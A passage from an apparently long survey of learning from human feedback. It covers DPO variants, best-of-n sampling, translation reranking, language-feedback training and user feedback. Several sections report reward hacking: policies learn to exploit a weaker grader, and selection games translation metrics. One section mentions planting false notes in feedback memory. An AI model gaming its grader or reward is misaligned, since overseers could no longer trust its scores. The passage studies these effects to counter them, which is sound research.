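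| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO scores highest in every column of the table, while IPO never beats DPO despite its better theory. KTO scores lower than DPO in three of the four columns, which contradicts the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues. Each team found its own method best on tests it chose. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no loss is best everywhere, and the two sets of results support this.

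The instruct models also depended on a kind of reward model for their training data, even though the loss does not include one. Each model generated five responses per prompt, and a separate model trained to rank responses picked the best and worst as the preference pair. Meng and colleagues report that a stronger reward model improved the results significantly.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

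The DPO loss depends only on Δ, so training on a preference pair can reduce the loss without making the chosen response more probable. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response in the worked example had *fallen* by 2 and that of the rejected response by 7. Then Δ = −2 − (−7) = 5, and the loss is 0.47 as before. Researchers call this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

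*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces the worst cases to pairs whose two responses are alike. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and the pair consists of two refusals, one slightly more polite. The model represents them similarly, so lowering the probability of the ruder refusal can also lower the probability of the polite one. The lost probability has to go to other responses, some of which may comply with the request. The researchers found that training a model to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability from the preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning, which made the model less safe. They devised a score for how similar a pair's internal representations are, and removing high-scoring pairs prevented the damage.

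The probability of a preferred response should sometimes fall. In the three-response example from the section on RLHF, B was better than A, but the best policy still made B slightly less likely because C was better than both. A DPO pair comparing A and B contains no information about C. The loss moves probability away from A and perhaps from B, but nothing in it directs that probability to a better response.

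One remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, −λ log π(w), which rewards making that response more probable. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) does this. In tests by Meng and colleagues, CPO did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both Mistral models, but on Arena-Hard the instruct model had a win rate of 22.6% with CPO, compared with 16.3% with DPO and 21.0% with SimPO. It may also help to leave out pairs of near-identical responses when collecting data. Labelers find such pairs hard to rank, so omitting them probably does little harm.

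### Ratings, wrong labels and single tokens

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, argue that a preference between two responses doesn't show whether either one is good. In their view, the model should imitate both if both are good, avoid both if both are bad, and push them apart only if one is good and the other is bad.

Their main method, RDPO, adds a rating gap G, which is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's:

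loss = −log σ(βΔ − (β/β₁)G)

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. With β and β₁ both at 0.1 and a rating gap of 1, the worked example gives σ(0.5 − 1), or 38%, and a loss of 0.97 instead of 0.47. Training therefore pushes the two responses further apart than DPO would. If the ratings are equal, the loss equals DPO's.

Ratings should help most when one response is much better than the other. A reward difference of 5 implies that people choose the better response 99.3% of the time, and a difference of 8 implies 99.97%. Telling these apart would take thousands of comparisons, but a rating can record the difference at once. In the known guarantees for methods that use only preferences, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential growth.

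The experiments involved training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and testing each on two benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. The experiments also simulated bad ratings by swapping the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs. This hardly affected RDPO with β₁ at 1/10, but performance dropped quickly at 1/40, where the method relies more on the ratings. A second method, ML-RDPO, can use pairs that lack ratings, and it still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

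However, the ratings came from GPT-4, and human ratings would probably be less consistent. RDPO also uses only the gap between two ratings, so it still can't distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones. Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings as an open question.

Preference labels can be wrong too. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data and trained models on the altered data. The table gives win rates according to a GPT judge. β-DPO, an earlier method, gives each pair a single weight.

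| Labels reversed | DPO | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 60.9% | 65.9% |

The first row is realistic, since it matches the error rate of about one in five estimated earlier from people's repeated comparisons.

PORT weights individual tokens, because a rejected response can contain good passages and a chosen one can contain mistakes. At each position, it compares the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses' tokens by their rank among all the tokens in the batch. If the rejected token ranks unusually high, PORT reduces the weight of that position because the label may be wrong. The method needs no reward model and almost no extra computation.

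The comparison is crude, since the tenth token of one answer has no particular connection with the tenth token of another. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, the weights can vary only between about 1.1 and 2.0. A constant weight of 1.5 would be equivalent to DPO with β 1.5 times as large, so part of the improvement may come from the overall scale and not from picking out bad tokens. PORT's lead also depended on the model. On another dataset with 30% of labels reversed, it reached 67.6% with Llama 2, against 56.8% for DPO. With the newer Qwen3, it reached 53.6%, slightly below the 53.8% of a method that filters out doubtful pairs.

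Zhu and colleagues reversed labels at random, and in one test they did so more often when the two responses were close in quality. Methods designed for scattered errors may not correct biases that real labelers share.

Since good labels are expensive, developers also want to train on the same pairs several times. With DPO, each repeated pass pushes the policy further from the reference model. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) slows this drift by applying PPO's clipping to whole responses and adding a KL penalty. Its versions of DPO and KTO matched or beat the originals and drifted much less over repeated passes, but the largest model trained had only a billion parameters.

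## Can feedback improve text without retraining the model?

Developers can use feedback to improve a model's text without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They can generate several responses and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest, or they can put people's corrections into the prompt. Both approaches work even when developers have no access to the weights. But generating several responses takes more computation for every request, and choosing the highest-scoring one favours responses that the reward model overrates.

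### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt independently, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The three-response example from the section on RLHF shows how this changes the probabilities. The reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With n = 4, the program returns A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.06. It returns A or B if no sample is C, which has probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The probability of returning B is therefore 0.35, and the probability of returning C is 0.59.

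Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.53, with a KL divergence of 0.56 from the reference model. The best possible policy at that KL divergence would average 1.55, so best-of-4 comes very close without any training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was similarly close to the optimum in small examples.

Researchers usually calculate the distance with a standard formula:

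KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher than a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) under best-of-n, which equals log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

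The derivation assumes that no two samples tie or repeat, so the formula is exact only if every response has a vanishingly small probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that in other cases it is an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers with different rewards, the true distance never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, that is about 0.0005. The formula is therefore accurate for essays but overstates the distance for a question with one obvious answer, like "What is the capital of France?" *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in another way, along with bounds for other measures of distance.

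### Why the gains shrink

Suppose we compare the best of n responses with one more response from the reference model. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the selected one wins with probability n/(n + 1), or less if there are ties.

| n | KL from reference, at most | Win rate against one response, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
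| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The first three extra responses add up to 30 percentage points. The 960 extra responses from 64 to 1,024 add less than two. The reward model that selected the responses also determines which ones win, and people may not agree with it.

The model has to read the prompt only once, but each extra response to choose from takes about as much computation to write and score as the one before. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested how much the extra responses help in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, using Qwen2.5 models to translate English into Chinese. On one automatic metric, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 with a single translation, 77.0 with the best of 8 and 79.1 with the best of 1,024. Larger models generally did better with the same computation. One exception was a 14-billion-parameter model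 choosing among about eight candidates, which matched a single translation from the 72-billion-parameter model with about a quarter of the memory.

Using the same n for every request also wastes computation on easy ones. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 translations per sentence. With 128 candidates, about 60% of sentences had achieved at least 95% of their possible gain, while many others were still improving. The model's uncertainty about its next tokens predicted moderately well how much a sentence would gain, but poorly how many candidates it would need.

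Another option is to keep sampling until a response meets a quality threshold. If the threshold is the top 10% of the model's output, this takes ten attempts on average and wins 95% of comparisons, while best-of-10 wins at most 91%. It also moves further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 2.30 instead of at most 1.40. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives more improvement for a given KL divergence, while repeated sampling gives more for a given amount of computation.

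### Choosing a translation

Much of the evidence on selection comes from machine translation, which has had good automatic scorers for years. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, scores a candidate by comparing it with the source sentence and a human reference translation. A new sentence has no human reference, so developers have to score its translations without one.

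Reranking uses a quality estimation model, such as COMET-QE or CometKiwi, which scores each candidate translation using only the source text. This is best-of-n sampling with a reward model made for translation.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the reference-based metric and treats the model's other samples as stand-ins for the reference. The score of a candidate h is its average similarity u to all n samples:

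score(h) = (1/n) × Σ u(h, y)

Suppose a model produces three translations of the Portuguese sentence from earlier sections, and a metric gives these similarities:

| Candidate | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The best food in the world is Portuguese." | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 2. "Portuguese food is the best in the world." | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 3. "The worst food in the world is Portuguese." | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

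MBR picks the first candidate because it is the most similar to the others. But if the second had been "The world's worst food is Portuguese", the two wrong translations would have raised each other's scores, and the third would have won with 0.80. MBR therefore relies on the model usually being right.

MBR also needs about n² comparisons for n samples, while reranking needs n scores. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 samples per sentence, which requires about a million comparisons. They compared the samples using BLEURT, another metric trained on human ratings, and had professional translators mark errors in the chosen translations. From English to German, the average error score fell from 2.03 with beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, to 1.57 with MBR. Human translations scored 0.39. The MBR translations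 were far less probable under the model than those from beam search and shared fewer words with the reference. From German to English, the error scores were already low and fell only slightly.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares reranking with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Annotators rated translations from 1 to 5. The large models were trained on more than 20 million sentence pairs and the small ones on about 200,000.

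| Method | Large, German | Large, Russian | Small, German | Small, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Reranking with several scores | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score on all four tests, but annotators never preferred the result. It also increased critical errors in the Russian translations from 49 to 80 in a separate count. Reranking with a weighted mix of four quality estimators and the model's own probability did better than beam search in every case, though the gains on the large models were too small to be sure of. The last method uses reranking to shorten the list of candidate translations before MBR, which also saves computation.

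### Selection that games the metric

Later work with stronger translation models found that selecting translations with a single metric may no longer help. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 translations per passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro and had people mark errors in six language pairs. Selecting with one metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and was sometimes significantly worse.

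In one example, a buyer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers in Chinese "not yet" and says it could ship in the afternoon. Two leading metrics selected a fluent but wrong translation, in which the seller does not have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, which modern models rarely need, so the metrics' mistakes about accuracy now outweigh the benefit.

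Using several metrics worked better. The 128 candidates were ranked by each metric, and the one with the best average rank was chosen. Human raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in those from greedy decoding. Different metrics have different weaknesses, so a bad translation is less likely to score well on all of them than on one.

Tan and colleagues appear to contradict this. They selected translations with CometKiwi alone, and human ratings of English-to-Japanese translations rose from 44.7 to 67.4 out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest model. But their baseline was a single random sample, which is usually worse than greedy output, so some of the improvement probably came from undoing the harm of random sampling. They also rated only 50 passages per model.

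Evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection doesn't solve the problem. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that selecting with one metric also inflates the scores of related metrics, because those metrics were trained on similar data and miss the same errors. The same thing happened with AI judges. When Prometheus 2 was used for selection, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell.

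Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the system ranked first by automatic evaluation in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human judges. That fits the warning, although reranking or MBR may not have been the cause.

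The same thing can happen with reward models for general text, where true quality may start to fall as n grows. A later section covers this overoptimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that look unusual for the model, because the reward model's scores are least reliable for those responses.

### Corrections in the prompt

A score can only help choose among responses the model has already written, but a comment can give the model new information. In the late-assignment example, the model wrote a polite email citing "unexpected challenges". If the student replies, "Don't make excuses, I just forgot", the model can write an honest version.

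Developers can also have the model criticise and revise its own text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in words, reports that this works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, particularly with small models. If an error comes from something the model doesn't know, the model won't find it by rereading. Test results, search results and error messages give the model outside information, though it may still misjudge what caused an error.

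A correction affects only the conversation it appears in unless a program saves it. *Bridging the Gap* cites 2022 work by Madaan and colleagues, who collected people's comments on how a model had interpreted their instructions. In this kind of feedback memory, a program stores each comment with the request that prompted it and retrieves it for similar requests. Suppose a user asks for "a word like *light*", gets "night", and comments that they wanted a similar meaning. When they later ask for "a word like *quick*", the program finds the earlier request and adds the comment to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so deleting the comment undoes the correction.

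Tayal and colleagues describe several later systems that store lessons from experience. Reflexion, from 2023, saved a model's comments on its own attempts and solved 91% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Tayal and colleagues also warn that a mistake in a stored note spreads to later answers, an old note can become wrong, and an attacker may be able to plant a false one. Finding the right note also gets harder as the store grows.

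MemBench, a 2025 benchmark, evaluates memory by how well a model performs later tasks with it. This measures what users care about, but a wrong answer could mean either that the program failed to find the stored note or that the model didn't use it. A test of feedback memory should also include requests where an old correction doesn't apply, such as when someone who wanted synonyms last week now wants rhymes.

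Developers can apply the same idea to all users by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every request. They collect comments on many responses, have a language model suggest changes to the instructions, try each version on a set of sample requests, and keep the best. Comments about made-up excuses might lead to the instruction "Do not invent reasons on the user's behalf." Choosing the highest-scoring version is again a form of best-of-n, so developers should test that version on new requests and, ideally, have people judge the results.

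### When the weights need to change

Selection works only if the model sometimes writes a good response and the scorer ranks it above the worse ones. If each response has a 10% chance of being good, 16 samples include at least one good response 81% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, that falls to 1.6%. Tan and colleagues saw both conditions fail in Icelandic. The smaller models often mixed in other languages such as Chinese, and models this weak in a language need more training in it. The neural metrics did not penalise the mixing. Their scores rose steadily with the number of samples, while scores based on shared words and characters dropped.

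Corrections in the prompt can supply a missing fact or a user's preference, but they only help if the model can already act on them. They also lengthen every prompt and may conflict as they accumulate. They suit preferences that belong to one user or change often, while skills that every user needs are better taught through training.

Even where selection works, it takes extra compute on every request, whereas training takes a lot of compute once and the model can then answer with a single response. Tan and colleagues compared best-of-8 with models trained by GRPO on a translation metric. At 3 billion parameters, best-of-8 did better on all three recent neural metrics. At 7 billion, the trained model did better on two of the three while generating one translation instead of eight. A developer with few requests would probably do better with selection, while one serving millions of users has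 good reason to train, for example by fine-tuning on the selected responses.

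## What can be learned from written criticism, corrections and marked errors?

A written comment can explain what is wrong with a response and how to fix it, while a score records only how good someone thought it was. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A model summarised a Reddit post as a question about whether its author should ask "her committed boyfriend if he lied about visiting an old flame". The reviewer wanted the summary to drop "committed", which the post doesn't emphasise. They also wanted it to mention that the suspected visit came early in the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it when both of them were drunk, and that he had lied before. When the model revised the summary without the comment, it kept "committed" and added that the author was torn. With the comment, it dropped the word and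 included the missing facts.

Responses with very different faults can also get the same score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos, which might both get 0.8.

More detailed feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner looking for a correct solution with several steps. Suppose there are five steps and ten options for each. If the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right, it may have to try 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. If it is told which step went wrong first, it can fix one step at a time, which takes about 10 × 5 = 50 attempts. If it is also told the correct step, it needs about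 five. The result assumes that the learner understands the feedback and that the feedback isn't systematically misleading.

Experiments with mathematics problems support the same conclusion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on right-or-wrong scores until it stopped improving. For 29% of its training problems, the model still failed all four attempts. When told that its answer was wrong, it solved 7% of these problems, and adding the correct final answer didn't help. With a step-by-step critique written by a model, it solved 55%.

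### Imitating revised responses

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the method of Scheurer and colleagues, uses comments to change the model itself:

1. A model writes a response, and a person comments on it.
2. A model receives the prompt, the response and the comment, and writes several revisions.
3. A program picks the revision that makes the best use of the comment.
4. Developers fine-tune a model to write that revision from the prompt alone.

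The last step leaves out the comment and the first draft, so the model has to learn to write the better version on its first attempt.

The 2022 experiment used only 100 comments, all written by two of the researchers. InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program chose the one whose meaning was closest to the comment, since comments often describe the ideal text. GPT-3's summaries beat those by Reddit users 51% of the time when the model was fine-tuned on the chosen revisions, and 44% of the time when it was fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts. The standard error was five percentage points, and one of the researchers did all the judging.

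For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 comments from paid labelers. A model trained with only 100 of them did worse than the model that had written the first drafts, so the earlier result did not replicate. The labelers' comments were more varied than the researchers' had been, and choosing the revision closest in meaning to the comment was no better than choosing at random. The team instead had a language model judge whether each revision incorporated the comment. The revision it chose beat a random one 56% of the time, but the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

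They also checked how much the comments contributed to the revisions.

| Summary | Preferred to the first draft | Fixes the comment's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revised with the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

About half of the final advantage came from just having the model try again. The comments also helped, but even the chosen revisions often failed to fix the main fault.

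After training on all 5,000 examples, the ILF model's summaries beat those written by the labelers 31.3% of the time. Summaries from a model trained to imitate the labelers' summaries did so 28.9% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, though ILF was ahead at every data size.

The same labelers had also compared two summaries of each post, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model that wrote the first drafts worked better than any of the fine-tuned models. Using it to pick from the ILF model's summaries instead raised the ILF model's win rate to 50.8%, level with the summaries the labelers wrote. The comments and comparisons therefore seem to have provided different information.

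More recent methods combine revision with reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing when every response in a group fails. Zhang and colleagues have the model revise its failed answers using a critique and add some of the revisions to the group, so that a correct one can score higher than the rest. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks by about 4.5 points compared with GRPO alone. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) instead describes training the model to predict the criticism its response will receive.

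### Marked errors and corrections

A useful comment on a long answer may still not identify the exact words at fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, note that a single reward is a sparse signal for long text, and that people struggle to compare responses that each contain several kinds of fault. They train a separate reward model for each type of error, and each model scores segments of the response.

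Suppose an answer has three sentences. The second is false, and the third repeats the first. One reward model scores the sentences +1, −1 and +1 for accuracy, and another scores them +1, +1 and −1 for repetition. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, their combined rewards are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning can then discourage the false sentence without discouraging the good one before it. This requires labelers to mark each type of error and developers to decide how much each type matters.

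MQM, the scheme for marking translation errors, also assigns 5 penalty points to a major error, 1 to a minor one and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error. "The worst food in the world are Portuguese" gets 6 points, for one major and one minor error. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024) reports an average of about one marked error per sentence. A single low quality score for the whole sentence therefore penalizes many correct words.

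Developers can train on these marks without a reward model. A simple method uses the ordinary loss, −log p, for unmarked tokens and −w log(1 − p) for marked ones, where w is the severity. If the model gave both "worst" (severity 5) and "are" (severity 1) a probability of 0.5, their losses would be 3.47 and 0.69, so training would push harder against the word that reverses the meaning. It is harder to decide how to treat the words after an error. "Food in the world" is good English, but training the model to imitate it here also teaches it to continue a false sentence.

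A post-edit also supplies the right words. Developers can fine-tune on the corrected translation or treat the original and corrected versions as a preference pair. But with DPO, a light edit produces a nearly identical pair, which can cause likelihood displacement, so it is safer to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the corrected version.

### Writing to a comment

Developers can train a model on a faulty response together with its criticism, instead of revising the response. Luo and colleagues call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy. An earlier method put a "good" or "bad" marker before each response, and this one extends it by replacing the marker with a whole comment, such as "correct but verbose". The model learns which responses go with which comments. In use, it receives a favourable comment along with the prompt and writes a response that would deserve it.

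If c is the comment, the ideal result of this training is

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

The three responses from the section on RLHF have reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If a reviewer would call them "correct and clear" with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, multiplying each response's two probabilities gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.18, which rescale to 16%, 28% and 56%. These rescaled probabilities are the best policy under the RLHF formula when β is 1 and the reward is log P(c | x, y), where c is the reviewer's comment, but ordinary supervised training can approximate them here.

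In a second stage, the model writes responses conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on what it wrote, and trains on those. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 27.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4%. The model had learned what the comments meant, since on one benchmark it was right 68.5% of the time when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given a harshly critical one.

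The method therefore did little better than training on scores. Mathematics is a demanding test because answers are clearly right or wrong, so scores work well. The reviewer was a small language model, GPT-5-nano, not a person. Luo and colleagues also used scores within the method to pick out the favourable comments. When those comments praised brevity, responses became shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so the team had to remove comments about length.

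### Making an expert's comments go further

Comments may be most valuable where only a few people can judge the work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied how to train on a limited supply of expert criticism. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each.

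Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the research plans, each writing a detailed critique and giving a score out of 100. No human experts took part. Both judges were much more capable than the models being trained, a gap meant to imitate people supervising a model that is less capable than they are at the task.

A copy of the weaker model, the grader, supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. After a while the policy learns to earn high rewards with outputs the expert would not rate highly. Training then pauses, the expert criticises a sample of the policy's latest outputs, the grader learns from the criticism, and training resumes.

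Ye and Benton measured success against the gain from training each model directly on the expert's scores, using roughly 100,000 samples. That training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain the cheaper methods recovered.

| Grader | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model as it was | 8% | 39% |
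| Given a grading guide based on the critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Changing the grader's instructions helped Qwen3-8B but not Haiku 4.5, which was already a fairly good grader. Fine-tuning worked for both. The fine-tuned graders received new criticism at fixed intervals, so nobody had to detect when training started to go wrong. When the researchers restarted story training from scratch, graders from the second and third rounds of criticism recovered the full gain, but a grader that had seen only critiques of the original model's stories did not.

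For the stories, they also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the run that recovered 100%. The policy learned to exploit this grader within 200 training steps after every update. In a smaller run, a grader trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. This is good evidence that the critiques contain the useful information, but the score-only grader also differed from the others in that it output a number directly. The others wrote out their reasoning first, which may itself make a grader harder to exploit.

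The figures also measure agreement with one Claude model, which supplied both the training signal and the final marks, so they don't show that human readers would like the stories. Human experts would probably be less consistent than the model. They would also be slow, since even the smallest fine-tuning run began with 3,000 critiques, which would take one person 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

### What if the criticism is wrong?

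Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on full critiques may learn to obey them even when they are mistaken. Labelers do make mistakes, as the conflicting HelpSteer3 comments on one program showed.

ILF is particularly vulnerable to mistaken comments because it selects the revision that follows the comment most closely. If the reviewer of the Reddit summary had misread the post and written that the boyfriend confessed, the method would have favoured a summary containing the confession. A mistaken comment can thus put a specific falsehood into the training data, whereas a mistaken score can only make a response look better or worse than it is. But another person can read the comment and spot the mistake, which is impossible with a score alone.

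The best protection against a bad critique is to judge the revision separately from the comment. Zhang and colleagues reward a revised solution only if its answer is correct, so following a bad critique earns no reward. Most tasks have no answer to check, but a labeler or reward model can still compare the revision with the first draft. Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 experiment used a similar check, selecting among the trained model's summaries with a reward model that was trained on comparisons without the comments. Comparisons won't help if the labelers making them share the critic's mistake.

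### Were rich formats underused?

Fernandes and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers underused the richer kinds of feedback. This accurately described practice. According to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024), researchers had used MQM marks to evaluate translation systems but not to fine-tune them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that human comments are still rare in preference data.

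Their work also shows that the missing comments could reveal when an AI judge is right for bad reasons. Some AI judges write a critique of two responses before choosing one, and developers usually reward them only for choosing correctly. With only two options, a judge can often choose correctly even if its critique is flawed. When critiques were checked against human comments on the same responses, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques.

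Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human comments. A second model learned from the comments which points a good critique should cover, and marked each one as correct, missing or wrong in the judge's critique. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 69.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% when trained on the choices alone. Reducing the same comments to a single similarity score, as Wang and colleagues had done, gave 66.3%. A stronger language model had turned the human comments into lists of points, so some of the improvement may have come from that model. Chatbots trained with the new judge won 42.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.5% without it.

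These gains are real but modest, and comments take a lot of work to write. In the 2023 summarization experiment, 5,000 comparisons were more useful than 5,000 comments, even though a comparison takes less work. None of these studies gave people a fixed number of hours and tested which format produced the better model. Fernandes and colleagues were right that developers were neglecting useful information, but developers also had good reason to collect comparisons first. The case for comments is stronger when qualified judges are scarce, or when a model keeps failing and the reason isn't clear from a score.

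## What can be learned from people using a deployed system?

People who use a chatbot often react to its answers, and their reactions can show developers where it went wrong. This feedback costs little to collect, and it comes from people who know what they wanted, which a labeler has to guess. Models have improved after training on it, though often only slightly. Only some users respond, their messages mix corrections with new requests, and they often can't tell whether an answer is right.

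Users give explicit feedback when a product asks for it, through thumbs-up buttons, star ratings or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is whatever their behaviour reveals without a request. Most implicit signals have more than one plausible reading:

| What the user does | A likely reading | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | It was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
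| Rephrases the question | The answer missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Complains | The answer was wrong | It was right but unwelcome |
| Changes the subject | The answer was good enough | The user gave up on it |
| Leaves | The user has what they need | The user gave up altogether |

People's mouse and eye movements carry some information about their preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers and tracked their gaze through webcams. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

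### Who responds, and what silence means

Few people use the rating buttons in a deployed system. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of Cider Chat use. In this chat tool for software developers, users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Suppose an answer satisfies 800 of the 1,000 people who receive it. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, developers see 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29% for an answer that satisfied 80% of users. Developers who knew both response rates could recover the true counts by dividing 8 by 0.01 and 20 by 0.1. They usually don't know the rates, because users who don't respond leave no record of whether they were satisfied.

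*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates differences of up to tenfold in how often users give feedback. It also cites deployed products where users respond 10 to 30 times as often on some topics as on others. A model trained on their votes would learn mostly about the topics that draw the most responses.

It is hard to learn from users who give no feedback. Counting them all as satisfied is wrong for those who gave up, and ignoring them is only sound if they resemble the users who responded. Data from long conversations is biased in a similar way, because people who get a good answer early tend to leave.

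### Star ratings and searches on eBay

In an early test with real users, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) compared explicit and implicit feedback on eBay product titles machine-translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers rated the translations of 69,412 titles from one to five stars. Half of the titles averaged five stars, so the ratings leaned towards approval.

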